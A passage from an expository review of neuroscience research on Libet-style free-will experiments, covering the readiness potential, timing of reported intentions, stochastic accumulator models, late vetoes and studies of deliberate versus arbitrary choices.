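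This seems a good explanation of the 2019 result, but it leaves open what the students were reporting. They were more likely to say yes the longer they had waited, so they were probably not guessing. In the best-fitting computer model, the answer depended on whether brain activity happened to rise or fall in the 200 ms *after* the tone. If that is correct, a student who says "yes, I was preparing" may be describing something that had not yet happened when the tone sounded.

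However, the recordings would look the same if the answers depended on some brain signal other than the RP. Gavenas and colleagues found one candidate, rhythmic activity over the motor cortex at 12 to 20 cycles a second, which usually weakens as people prepare to move. It was weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers, but the evidence is mixed, since one statistical test found a clear difference and another slightly favoured no difference.

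### Knowing the next word

In their 2026 typing experiments, Huang and colleagues asked people to report something more definite. Participants typed words from a category, such as animals. When a tone interrupted them between words, they said whether they had been about to type the next one and, if so, which word.

The tone stopped the person from typing the word, so the researchers had to estimate when the person would have typed it. They based this estimate on each person's usual pauses, which grew longer as words became harder to find. They then calculated how long before the estimated time a person was equally likely to answer yes or no. This was 1.08 seconds in the first experiment and 1.30 seconds in the second. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.77 seconds. After simulating likely errors in their method, the researchers raised both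 estimates to more than 1.7 seconds.

In the second experiment they also recorded brain activity from 26 people. Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, they found a stronger RP-like shift before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. They found weaker evidence that activity had already begun to favour the side of the brain controlling the hand that would type the first letter. This weaker result was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the analysis with a different electrical reference on 20 of the participants.

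The two studies may disagree because their participants were asked about different things. A student who is going to press the space bar at some point can judge only from a vague feeling of readiness, while someone who has just thought of "giraffe" knows which word comes next and can prove it by typing it. But the brain activity could have come from either finding the word in memory or preparing to type it. The shift before the tones was larger than the one before uninterrupted words, which suggests that more than ordinary preparation was involved. Ordinary preparation should have produced a smaller shift before the tones, because they came at varying times before the expected movement and averaging would have blurred it.

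Huang and colleagues say their results are hard to reconcile with the view that intentions are merely explanations that people make up after acting. The experiment is persuasive on this point because people named a word they had not typed, so they can't have inferred their intention from seeing themselves type it. Some of them may have thought of the word only after the tone and believed they already had it in mind, but they would then have been mistaken about timing by a fraction of a second rather than explaining an act they had completed.

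### What the question does to the answer

Having to report an intention may affect the brain activity researchers want to compare it with. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006), in *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, note that people in an earlier experiment of theirs had more activity in the presupplementary motor area when they had to time their intentions. The same researchers later disturbed this area with magnetic pulses.

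Kong and colleagues found something similar in the RP. When no tone followed the key press, the early part of the RP, from 1.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, was larger if people had to report when they decided than if they had to report when they pressed. This is compatible with Libet's finding that the reporting task did not affect the RP's onset, because an RP can grow larger without starting earlier. But we can no longer assume that asking people to report W leaves the RP unchanged.

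Kong and colleagues interpret their result as a challenge to the idea that the early RP is an entirely unconscious stage. The result shows that when people deliberately pay attention to their decisions, this affects brain activity that comes before the reported decision. But they may not have been aware of a particular urge at that point, since attention could strengthen the activity well before any urge became noticeable.

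The influence may also run from the RP to the report. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) reanalyses five earlier experiments by the same group and argues that the RP is among the last stages of processing before a movement. The RP would therefore be useful information for someone who has to say whether an intention is present, and in some experiments it might even prompt the report. If people use the RP in this way, we should expect it to come before W, and this order would not show that they noticed their intention too late.

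This account works only if people can detect something about the RP, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gavenas and colleagues found no sign that people can detect the early RP, while the typing experiments did find a connection. The answer may depend on the task, as *Tuning into the brain* allows.

Training also affects when people report their intentions. Shum and colleagues had participants practise timing the key press before they timed their intentions, because earlier researchers had found that people then separate the two more clearly. A team at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow reported in 2023 that W depended on the procedure, while the start of the RP did not. Practice may teach people to notice urges they had previously missed, or people who have just reported when they moved may assume that the researchers want a different, earlier time for the intention. We cannot tell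 from the reports alone which explanation is right.

### A man with a brain implant

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a man whose spinal injury had left him unable to move his hand unaided. He had 96 electrodes in his primary motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands towards the muscles. A computer detected when he was trying to close his hand and stimulated his forearm to close it. His hand then squeezed a ball, and a tone sounded 300 ms later.

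This let the researchers separate events that normally occur together. They could close his hand when he hadn't intended it, or detect his intention and leave the hand still. In each trial he watched a clock like Libet's and reported the time of his intention, the movement or the tone.

When everything worked normally, the participant placed his intention 71 ms before the movement. When the computer detected an intention but did not move his hand, he placed the intention about 200 ms earlier than usual. When his hand closed without his intending it, he placed the movement about 170 ms later than usual. So an intention and a movement seemed closer together when both occurred, as an act and its effect do in ordinary binding. This is another sign that what happens after an intention affects when people say they had it.

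The researchers then compared his reports with the firing of cells in the motor cortex. In trials without movement, the average firing rate began to rise clearly 14 ms after the reported time of the intention. The timing is less exact than this figure suggests, since the rise was still easy to see when the researchers shifted the individual reports at random by up to about 120 ms. They concluded that the experience of intending and the activity in the motor cortex begin at roughly the same time.

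In the earlier recordings from epilepsy patients, cells further forward in the brain began changing their activity well before W. Together, the two studies fit a sequence in which preparation begins in those areas and people become aware of an intention at about the time the preparation reaches the motor cortex. Awareness would then come late, but not after the brain had finished preparing the movement.

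This evidence comes from only one man, however, who had spent years without normal control of his hand and was highly practised with the implant. He also reported movements and tones as happening about half a second earlier than they did. Noel and colleagues emphasise that he judged the interval between a movement and a tone well, so his reports may be reliable about the order and spacing of events. But comparing an intention with the firing of cells requires the reported time of the intention to be accurate, or at least a good estimate of its error. An error of half a second is far larger than the difference of 14 ms.

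### Pooling the experiments

In 2021 Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of 37 Libet-style studies in a meta-analysis. Overall, the RP came first, then W, then the movement, as Libet had found. But only a few of the studies allowed them to compare the start of the RP with W, the comparison that matters most for Libet's conclusion, so their estimate of that gap was uncertain.

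More experiments would reduce the uncertainty from small samples but would not remove an error that all the experiments share. If people judge the time of an urge partly from the time of the movement, W will be too late in every laboratory that uses the clock, and averaging the results will give a more precise figure that is still too late.

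## What the readiness potential reflects, 2010 to 2026

To tell whether the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding, we need an accurate W, and we also need to know what has happened in the brain by the time the readiness potential (RP) begins. Libet took its onset to be the start of the process that ends in the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* calls this the classical interpretation. On this view, the RP is preparation for one particular movement, and the motor cortex becomes steadily more excitable until the movement happens.

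In 2010 the psychologists Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller tested whether the readiness potential (RP) is specific to moving. They asked people to decide, when they heard a tone, whether to press a key. RP-like activity came before the decision, but it was no stronger when people decided to press than when they decided not to. Trevena and Miller concluded that Libet's results gave no evidence that the brain starts movements unconsciously.

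However, the tone makes this task different from Libet's. People knew they might be about to press, so they may have got their hand ready on every trial. That preparation would produce the same activity whether or not they then decided to press. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the activity being a decision to press than against it being preparation.

Other findings also suggest that the RP has a more general source. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that Alexander and colleagues found an RP when people made choices without moving, and that moving made no significant difference to its size. Similar slow shifts appear when people wait for a cue to respond or for feedback on their performance. In *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) consider it unresolved whether these shifts are distinct from the RP. Anticipation may therefore contribute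 to the RP, but this does not explain why the RP rises so gradually.

### A noisy signal and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed an explanation of the readiness potential in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. Researchers often model decisions, such as those about moving dots, by assuming that the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Libet's task provides no such evidence, but Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain uses the same mechanism and that random fluctuations in its own activity take the signal over the threshold.

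The signal behaves rather like water in a leaking bucket under a running tap. The fuller the bucket, the faster it leaks, so the water settles at the level where it leaks out as fast as it flows in. If someone keeps knocking the bucket, some water will eventually spill over the rim, even if the tap alone would never fill it.

The model is called a leaky stochastic accumulator. It moves forward in steps of a thousandth of a second, and at each step the signal, x, changes by a small amount:

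change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2012 model |
|---|---|---|
| x | Current level of the signal | Starts each trial at 0 |
| I | Constant input | 0.11 |
| k | Leak: how quickly the signal decays | 0.5 |
| c | Size of the noise | 0.1 |
| ξ | Random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | New at every step |
| Δt | Length of a step | 0.001 seconds |
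| β | Threshold that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

The constant input represents a general pressure to move at some point. Participants could have waited indefinitely, but they knew they were there to press a button and rarely waited longer than about 20 seconds.

Suppose the signal has reached 0.2. In the next step, the constant input adds 0.00011, the leak removes 0.0001, and the noise typically adds or removes about 0.003. The noise is by far the largest, but its ups and downs partly cancel out over time, while the input is always positive. Over a second, the input adds 0.11 and the noise typically shifts the signal up or down by about 0.1.

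The noise averages zero, so the signal stops rising on average when the input equals the leak:

I − kx = 0, so x = I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

This is below the threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the signal would climb towards 0.22 and stay there, and the person would never move.

To see how far noise carries the signal from this level, we can work out its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. At each step, the leak multiplies the signal's distance from 0.22 by (1 − kΔt), and the noise adds c²Δt to the variance. Once the spread has settled, the two effects balance:

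variance = (1 − kΔt)² × variance + c²Δt

If we multiply out the square and ignore the tiny term containing Δt², this gives

variance = c²/2k = 0.01/1 = 0.01

The standard deviation is therefore 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above the long-run average, or about 0.8 standard deviations, so ordinary fluctuations will reach it before long. In this version of the model, the constant input makes a movement likely soon and the noise sets the exact moment. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be nearly four standard deviations above the average, and the signal would hardly ever reach it.

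### How averaging produces a ramp

Suppose share prices move at random, and we look at the weeks before each of a hundred shares first reached £10. On average, the prices will have risen during those weeks, because we chose moments when the price had just reached a new high. This would be true even if nobody could have predicted any of those moments.

Researchers make a similar selection when they line up brain recordings at the moment of movement. In the model, the signal is at the threshold whenever a movement begins. The signal changes only slightly from one step to the next, so it was close to the threshold just beforehand. Further back, the trials have less in common, and their average gets closer to the signal's usual level.

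We can estimate the shape of this curve. If we picked moments simply because the signal was at 0.298, its average level *s* seconds earlier would be

0.22 + 0.078 × e^(−0.5s)

The average would be 0.231 four seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. The model's actual curve is steeper near the end, because the first crossing triggers the movement and the signal must have stayed below the threshold until then. The RP is a negative shift, so the curve looks like an RP when turned upside down.

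No single trial has to contain this smooth ramp. The curve also has no true beginning, because it gradually flattens further back in time. That may be one reason Libet's two measures put the start of the same student's RP half a second apart.

Crayfish show a similar build-up one or two seconds before they start walking of their own accord. Schurger and colleagues thought their model could explain this, because slow random fluctuations occur in the nervous systems of very different animals.

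### Waiting times and clicks

Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people who pressed a button with their thumb in a version of Libet's task. They chose the input, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long people waited before pressing. They used the same values to simulate brain activity and compared the result with the average RP of the 14 people who had one. From three seconds to 150 ms before the press, the two curves matched closely (r² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

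The researchers had not adjusted these values to fit the readiness potential, and nearby values fitted it less well. But many smooth rising curves look alike, so a close match does not rule out other explanations.

In a second experiment, 13 people did the same task, but on some trials an unpredictable click told them to press as quickly as possible. If the signal is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when the click comes, and the person should then respond faster. Schurger and colleagues compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. As they had predicted, the signal was more negative before the fast responses, and the difference was already present in the half-second before the click.

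People could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect. They might have been about to press anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened and excluded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, when people might have been readier to move in general.

These results support the idea that slow fluctuations affect how quickly people can move. It is less certain that the same fluctuations trigger spontaneous movements. For example, a momentary rise in alertness might make both people's brain activity more negative and their responses faster. Schurger and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that the RP *could* reflect spontaneous activity.

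### When the brain decides

If the model is right, the RP begins before the brain has decided to move. Schurger and colleagues reserve the word "decision" for the moment when the signal crosses the threshold, which they place about 150 ms before the button press. Until then, the fluctuation might die away without any movement. They give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. The reader will probably take a sip eventually, but a random fluctuation may determine whether it happens now or half a second later.

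The people in the experiment reported an average W of 152 ms before the press, almost exactly when the model places the decision. On this account, Libet measured the gap between awareness and the start of some activity that came before the decision. In the 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues call this a "late-decision" account and Libet's an "early-decision" account. They argue that theirs is simpler because it does not have to explain why the brain would wait up to a second to move after deciding to.

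They also cite an experiment that measured how easily signals pass from the motor cortex through the spinal cord to the muscles. Transmission did not change until the last 100 ms before the muscle contracted, when it abruptly became easier. If the RP were a gradual increase in motor cortex excitability, we might have expected an earlier change.

The agreement with W is weaker evidence. Schurger and colleagues placed the decision 150 ms before the press because the lateralised readiness potential (LRP) was changing fastest then, and they attributed later activity to carrying out the movement. The model itself did not predict that time. Also, if people partly infer W from when they moved, as the experiments with delayed beeps suggest, W will fall close to the movement whether the brain decides early or late.

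Recordings from single neurons show activity well before W. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Aflalo and colleagues of tetraplegic patients with electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex. Activity there built up over about a second to trigger a movement, and some movements came before the patient had consciously decided to move. These early movements seem to show the brain deciding first, but a computer produced some of the movements by reading the patients' brain activity, and it may have responded to activity that would not have been enough to move a healthy limb.

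The 2012 model did not try to explain W. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) added a second threshold slightly below the one that triggers movement. In this model, when the signal crosses the lower threshold, the brain is warned that a movement is probably coming and uses this as one of several clues to when the urge began. If the signal climbs slowly, it takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, so W should be earlier.

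Signals tend to climb more slowly on trials where people wait longer. Schurger therefore made the new prediction that W would be earlier after long waits, and confirmed it using data from the 2012 experiment rather than from new participants.

### Looking for the signal when nobody moves

If the RP comes from fluctuations that are always present, similar activity should occur when nobody moves. In 2020, Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard tested this by searching other brain recordings for stretches that resembled the average RP. Their paper cast doubt on Schurger's own theory, as Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* points out.

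The search found many matches, which were just as common when people were not allowed to act as in the periods leading up to a voluntary action. These matches were poor evidence for the model, because activity with the right shape over time usually had the wrong distribution over the scalp, and vice versa. The same search also found RP-like events in computer-generated noise. Travers and colleagues concluded that the matches were false alarms and that they had no evidence of a real RP except just before an action.

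In the 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues replied that the noise in a scalp recording is about ten times as large as the RP, so such a search will mostly find noise. The weaker fluctuations that the model depends on could still be there, and recordings from inside the brain might reveal them. This is a fair reply, but it means that nobody has yet observed the activity that, according to the model, is always present.

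Another challenge comes from how much brain activity varies between trials. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) asked people to wait for a target to appear. In some blocks they could skip ahead whenever they liked, and in others they skipped when told to. Recordings from different trials became more alike as the action approached in both cases, but they did so faster before self-initiated actions.

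The model predicts some of this drop in variability, since signals that all end at the same threshold must become more similar as they approach it. Researchers can explain the extra drop before self-initiated actions by making the model's noise decrease over time, but they then need to explain why it decreases. One possibility is that the brain is preparing to act. Schurger and colleagues argue in the 2021 review that a change before an event need not be intentional preparation for it, so a fall in variability is no better evidence of preparation than the RP itself. That is true, but the original model gave no reason to expect less noise before self-initiated actions in particular.

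### How much the noise contributes

Many summaries of the model suggest that noise does most of the work. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that this is misleading. They simulated 10,000 trials with the 2012 values and added up the contributions of the constant input and the noise before each threshold crossing. The constant input contributed 0.7 on average and the noise contributed about zero. (The threshold is only 0.298 because the leak removes the rest.)

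They compare this to a strong person pushing hard against a stuck door. If a weaker person rattles the door slightly and it opens, both were needed, but the strong person supplied most of the force.

However, noise pushes the signal down as often as up, so its total would average about zero even if it determined the timing of every movement. Bogler and colleagues accept that, in this model, only noise can explain why people wait longer on some trials than others. Their analysis is a stronger objection to the idea that the constant input first brings the signal close to the threshold and noise then determines when the signal crosses it. In their simulations, the average signal took about five seconds to reach 90 per cent of its long-run level, and by then people had already moved in 53 per cent of trials.

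In Schurger's 2018 version of the model, the signal would reach the threshold without noise. The input is 0.1 and the leak is 0.6, so the signal would climb towards 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, which is above the threshold of 0.126. The noise still affects when the person moves.

Bogler and colleagues also describe a model with no noise during the trial. Each trial begins with a random starting level and a random speed, and the signal then climbs steadily to the threshold. This model also reproduces the spread of waiting times and the shape of the RP. It predicts faster responses to clicks too, because some clicks come when the signal is already near the threshold. But in this model, the time of the movement is set at the start of the trial, several seconds before it happens.

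We therefore cannot tell from the 2012 tests whether the brain decides early or late. Bogler and colleagues point out that researchers have only inferred the model's noise from averages, never measured it directly. The noise also stands for everything the model leaves out. It might be truly random, or it might include unconscious processes that favour moving at a particular moment.

Studies of rats have not settled the question either. In one, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a smaller one. Some neurons in their motor cortex fired at a rate that matched how long the rat would wait, while the firing rate of others rose to a fixed level just as the rat gave up. Schurger takes the first group to be the inputs to an accumulator and the second to be its outputs. Bogler and colleagues reply that the first group predicted the waiting time mostly around the start of the trial,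 or before it. Those neurons might have reflected how soon the rat expected the large reward.

### Other models and a better comparison

Other researchers explain the RP through slow, spontaneous changes in the brain's electrical activity, without an accumulator. On this theory, people are somewhat more likely to move when the activity is negative. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, about two-thirds of spontaneous movements come during a negative shift and one-third during a positive one. If the shifts were all the same size, averaging across all the movements would still produce an RP, but it would be only a third as large as a single shift.

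The 2021 review mentions two further possibilities. People might mentally rehearse the movement repeatedly, and move when a rehearsal coincides with a favourable fluctuation. Alternatively, brief motivational signals might arrive at random times and add up until they trigger a movement. In both cases the average would still rise slowly, but partly because of processes that we might reasonably attribute to the person, such as imagining or wanting the movement.

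In 2024, Gavenas, Schurger and others used a network of simulated neurons to show how slow fluctuations could arise. The neurons formed competing clusters, and slow-acting connections between neurons kept activity from changing quickly. The network's activity began to ramp up about two seconds before it crossed a threshold, without any signal for when to act. The model also predicted that neurons whose activity climbed together would already have related firing patterns before the climb, and the researchers found this pattern in recordings from the human medial frontal cortex. These results make the accumulator model more biologically plausible, but they don't show that the fluctuations cause people's movements.

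In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues returned to the problem of studying only recordings that end in a movement. Fifteen people looked at pictures of nature. On some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture, and on others the picture changed by itself after a similar time. The researchers then tested whether a computer program could tell from brain activity that a press was coming.

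When the program compared activity just before a press with activity earlier in the same trial, it seemed to detect the press a second or more in advance. Fried and colleagues had used this kind of comparison with their epilepsy patients. But the program gave similar results with artificial noise that contained no early sign of a movement. When it compared activity before presses with activity before automatic picture changes, it could reliably tell the two apart only from about 100 ms before the press.

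This is a much better comparison, and it suggests that the early build-up does not commit people to moving. The journal's reviewers warned that the program might have missed a weak early signal, especially with only 15 people. Its accuracy seemed slightly above chance before the last 100 ms, but not significantly so. Each prediction also used the previous half-second of activity, so it is hard to say exactly when the useful information appeared.

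The result is difficult to reconcile with that of Travers and colleagues. If a distinctive RP occurs only before movements, the program should have been able to use it. The RP may be too weak to detect on a single trial, or part of it may reflect anticipation of the next picture, since a slight build-up also occurred before the automatic changes.

### Awareness and the threshold

If the brain decides to move only when the signal crosses a threshold, the long gap between the RP and W is no longer evidence that the brain decides before the person is aware of it. Schurger and colleagues go further in the 2021 review and conclude that awareness of the intention would then coincide with the decision, "as common sense would suggest". But it is also common sense that the awareness helps to cause the movement, and the model does not show this. The threshold crossing might cause both the awareness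 and the movement, as in the barometer example.

The equation has no term for awareness. In Schurger's 2018 version, crossing the lower threshold helps determine when people say they had the urge, but it does not affect the signal, so removing that threshold would not change when the simulated person presses the button. An epiphenomenalist about conscious intention would expect this arrangement. But Schurger left awareness out because the aim was to explain W, not because there was evidence that awareness has no effect. A different model could let awareness stop a movement or make one more likely, and might fit the same data.

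RPs also occur when people seem to have no conscious intention to move. In a 1990 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, Keller and Heckhausen asked people to count backwards in threes and watched for small movements of their hands. RPs came before even the movements people had not noticed making, although these RPs were smaller than those before conscious movements. According to the 2021 review, RPs also occurred when people under hypnosis moved a wrist without consciously intending to. If the accumulator model explains these RPs too, a signal can cross the threshold without awareness, though awareness might still have an effect when present.

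*The performance of mind* (2026) gives consciousness a role before activity reaches the threshold. Like Nahmias and Schlosser, it emphasises people's earlier conscious decision to move, and it describes the build-up of activity that follows as "consciously guided". That decision may well have supplied some of the model's constant input. But the model represents this input only as a number, so an unconscious urge could supply it equally well. To find out whether the conscious plan matters, an experimenter would have to change what people plan to do and see whether their movements change as a result.

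## Late vetoes and choices with consequences, 1985 to 2026

Libet thought that consciousness could stop a movement even though it came too late to start one. In 1985 he also left open the possibility that a movement needs a conscious trigger, but he later doubted this. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he pointed out that people make habitual movements without noticing any wish to make them, so at least these movements do not need a conscious trigger.

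Libet estimated that a conscious veto would have about 100 ms to stop a movement. His students reported wanting to move about 200 ms before the muscle became active. He subtracted 50 ms for the error in their skin-pulse reports, and another 50 ms because he thought the rest of the brain could no longer interfere once the motor cortex was activating nerve cells in the spinal cord.

Some students said that they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. Libet had no recordings of these vetoes, because his equipment saved brain activity only when a muscle became active. He relied instead on his experiment in which students were to prepare to move at a set time but stop 100 to 200 ms before it. He took the large readiness potential (RP) before they stopped as proof that they had been preparing to move. But they knew all along that they would stop, so they may never have intended to move. Everyday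 life provides better evidence that people can suppress an urge, such as Libet's example of someone who wants to shout an obscenity at a professor but keeps quiet.

### Where a veto comes from

If the brain prepares an urge before the person is aware of it, it presumably does the same with a decision to suppress the urge. Libet's theory that awareness requires about half a second of brain activity strengthens this objection. If someone becomes aware of deciding to stop 100 ms before a movement is due, the brain activity behind that awareness must have begun about 600 ms before the movement. The RP begins about 550 ms before it, so the brain would have to begin preparing to stop the movement before it began preparing the movement itself.

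Libet answered that a veto controls an urge, which is different from becoming aware of one. He wrote that no theory of mind and brain logically requires earlier brain activity to determine what a conscious control function does, and that no experiment had shown such activity determines it. He also distinguished awareness of a decision from its content. Unconscious activity may have to precede the awareness, and unconscious processes may supply considerations for and against moving, but he thought the person could still accept or reject the movement without those processes determining the choice.

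No experiment had supported this or ruled it out. Libet seems to have exempted the veto because he wanted it to be free. A decision that no earlier brain activity determines would also conflict with causal closure unless it happened by chance, and a chance veto would not give people the control Libet had in mind. Reimer notes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that many critics objected to the veto because it implied a non-physical mind acting on the brain.

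Libet could have kept the veto without exempting it from unconscious causes. A conscious decision to stop could have unconscious causes and still stop the movement, just as a fire alarm set off by smoke still empties the building. Velmans had suggested that a veto that begins unconsciously is still the person's own choice. Libet rejected this, arguing that we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, such as during an epileptic seizure. But someone having a seizure cannot respond to reasons, whereas someone who holds back an insult because a child is listening has responded to one, even if the response began unconsciously.

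That dispute is about responsibility. To refute epiphenomenalism about conscious intention, Libet would have needed to show that being aware of an urge affects whether people stop. An unconscious process might produce both the awareness and the stopping.

### The point of no return

Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, scanned people who prepared hand movements and then either completed them or chose to cancel them. Part of the fronto-median cortex, near the midline of the frontal lobes, was more active when people cancelled. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Area Responsible for ‘Self-Control’ Found in the Human Brain* (2007), this area is separate from the one associated with taking action. This suggests cancelling a movement involves more than letting the preparation fade.

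In Scientific American's *Impulse Stopping*, Brass says the inhibition might act directly on the motor cortex or on areas that help form intentions to move. In the second case, the person might lose the intention instead of holding it back. Blood flow changes too slowly for the scans to show whether people became aware of deciding to cancel before this activity began. Cancelling also produces no visible movement, so it is hard to check that someone had been about to act.

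In 2016 Schultze-Kraft and colleagues controlled the timing by having a computer tell people when to stop. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes, participants saw a green light, waited about two seconds, and then pressed a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random, and the researchers used recordings from this stage to train a classifier to detect RPs. The computer then turned on the red light when the classifier detected one, though its predictions were imperfect.

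People could still stop after an RP had started, so its start did not commit them to moving. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?*, they could keep from moving if the red light came on more than 200 ms before the movement would have begun. The researchers called this limit the point of no return.

This does not necessarily rule out Libet's veto, even though people report wanting to move only about 200 ms beforehand. The researchers measured from when the light came on, and people typically take around 200 ms to react to a light, so the brain may have been able to halt the movement until much later. Someone who stops unprompted does not have to wait for a light, but still needs time to respond to the urge. If that takes as long as responding to a light, Libet's 100 ms is not enough. The veto would have more time if people become aware of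 their urges earlier than they report, as the experiments with delayed beeps suggest.

According to *Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*, Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated a different limit, about 130 ms, in their experiment with tones. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the limit probably varies from trial to trial, and that it might be impossible to tell on a single trial whether the limit has passed. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes experiments in which people sometimes stopped before making a visible movement, even though their muscles had begun to respond. Libet's assumption that nothing can stop a movement in the last 50 ms before the muscle responds may therefore be too strict.

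The red-light experiment is good evidence that an RP does not commit people to moving, but it does not test whether people can veto a movement on their own initiative. Participants were following an instruction, and they may have stopped without first noticing that they intended to press. To test Libet's proposal, researchers would need to find out when people thought of stopping without a prompt, and whether being aware of the urge to press made them more likely to stop.

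### A thousand dollars for charity

Critics have long objected that flicking a wrist is a poor example of a decision. Researchers call the choice of when to flick arbitrary, because nothing is at stake between the options. They call a choice deliberate when people make it for reasons that matter to them, as they usually do when picking a university.

Libet defended generalising from simple movements to choices with consequences by pointing out that a physicist had measured the charge on an electron in a single system, and the result holds for electrons everywhere. Critics deny that all choices are alike, whereas physicists have good reason to think that all electrons are. Libet's better argument was that even a carefully considered act needs a final intention to act now, since people can deliberate all day and do nothing. Students who had roughly planned when to move reported this intention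 at about the same time as those who had not. If the same is true of all actions, Libet's results apply to the last step of every deliberate choice, but not to the choice itself, which the person might have made consciously hours earlier.

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary choices directly. Participants rated a list of 50 causes. They then saw the names of two non-profit organisations at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate blocks, the organisation they chose could receive $1,000, while in arbitrary blocks each organisation could receive $500 whichever key they pressed. A lottery determined which donations the researchers made. Some pairs were easy to choose between, because the participant had rated one cause much higher than the other, and some were hard.

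| Type of choice | Average time to respond | Choices matching earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

These figures suggest that people weighed the options in the deliberate blocks and mostly ignored them in the arbitrary ones. A clear RP came before arbitrary choices, but the average signal before deliberate choices was not reliably different from zero. The lateralised readiness potential (LRP), which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was about the same before both kinds of choice. The difference in the RP remained when the researchers matched response times more closely by comparing each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones.

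Maoz and colleagues concluded that the readiness potential (RP) was absent before deliberate choices, or at least much smaller. Complete absence is hard to establish with 18 people. One of their analyses was inconclusive, and in another the data were only about three times as likely if there was no RP as if there was one. Five of the 18 showed a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

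They explained the difference by extending the accumulator model. In their version, random fluctuations in motor areas trigger arbitrary choices when they reach a threshold, so average activity rises before the movement. In deliberate choices, a different part of the brain compares the options and triggers the movement. The fluctuations continue, but they can be at any level when the person moves, so the model predicts only a very slight slope in the average. That slope could be why the RP did not disappear completely in every analysis.

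If people can make a deliberate choice without an RP, then the RP is not necessary for voluntary action, and Libet's argument from its early onset does not apply to such choices. But the brain may still have prepared the choice in a way that averaged scalp recordings miss, for example through activity in only a few cells or at very different times on different trials. Maoz and colleagues expected other brain activity to precede deliberate choices, since denying this would imply dualism. They did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, so their results cannot show whether awareness came before or after the brain settled on a charity.

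### Money, whales and a bungee jump

A later study also involving Maoz, *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern. The researchers had predicted that the RP would be similar or smaller before deliberate choices, but it was larger.

Their 50 participants collected virtual paint to fill buckets. On each trial, they chose between two offers by squeezing a grip in their left or right hand. Each offer combined a balloon and a token, which stood for different amounts of paint in different colours. In the arbitrary condition, filling a bucket earned nothing. In the easy condition, people could earn money from either the balloons or the tokens, and in the hard condition from both, so they had more to weigh up.

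The evidence for a larger RP was modest. The data were about three times as likely if the RP's slope differed between hard and arbitrary choices as if it did not. The ratio was only about two for easy versus arbitrary choices. The RP showed little sign of differing between easy and hard choices, although people said they had deliberated more over the hard ones. Pech and colleagues concluded that the RP depends on whether an action serves a goal, not on how much the person deliberates.

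People also squeezed harder when they could earn money. Pech and colleagues treated the extra force as a sign that the action was more strongly willed. But they cited earlier research in which the RP was larger when people had to exert more effort. The harder squeeze may therefore explain part of the increase in RP.

The two studies differed in other ways that might explain their opposite results. Maoz's participants pressed a key as soon as they had decided and chose between charities with different aims. Pech's participants had to wait at least a second, used grips that recorded force only ten times a second, and compared amounts of money meant for themselves.

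Pech and colleagues describe three further experiments that found no significant difference in the RP. In one, people played either a game in which they tried to save a cartoon whale or a version with no particular goal. In another, people gave moral judgements after researchers told some of them, falsely, that real criminal trials would use their answers. In the third, two people jumped from a height of one metre and made a bungee jump over a 192-metre drop. The studies' statistics could not distinguish a real similarity from a lack of data. Researchers therefore do not know whether the RP is usually larger or smaller when more is at stake, which makes it a poor general marker of when people decide.

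### Free and forced choices

In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for signals other than the usual readiness potential. They asked 49 adults to collect balloons. On free trials, a balloon had two colours and people chose one. On forced trials, it had one colour, which they had to accept. In both cases they pressed the same key with the right middle finger once they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards, so they did not have to choose between movements while choosing a colour.

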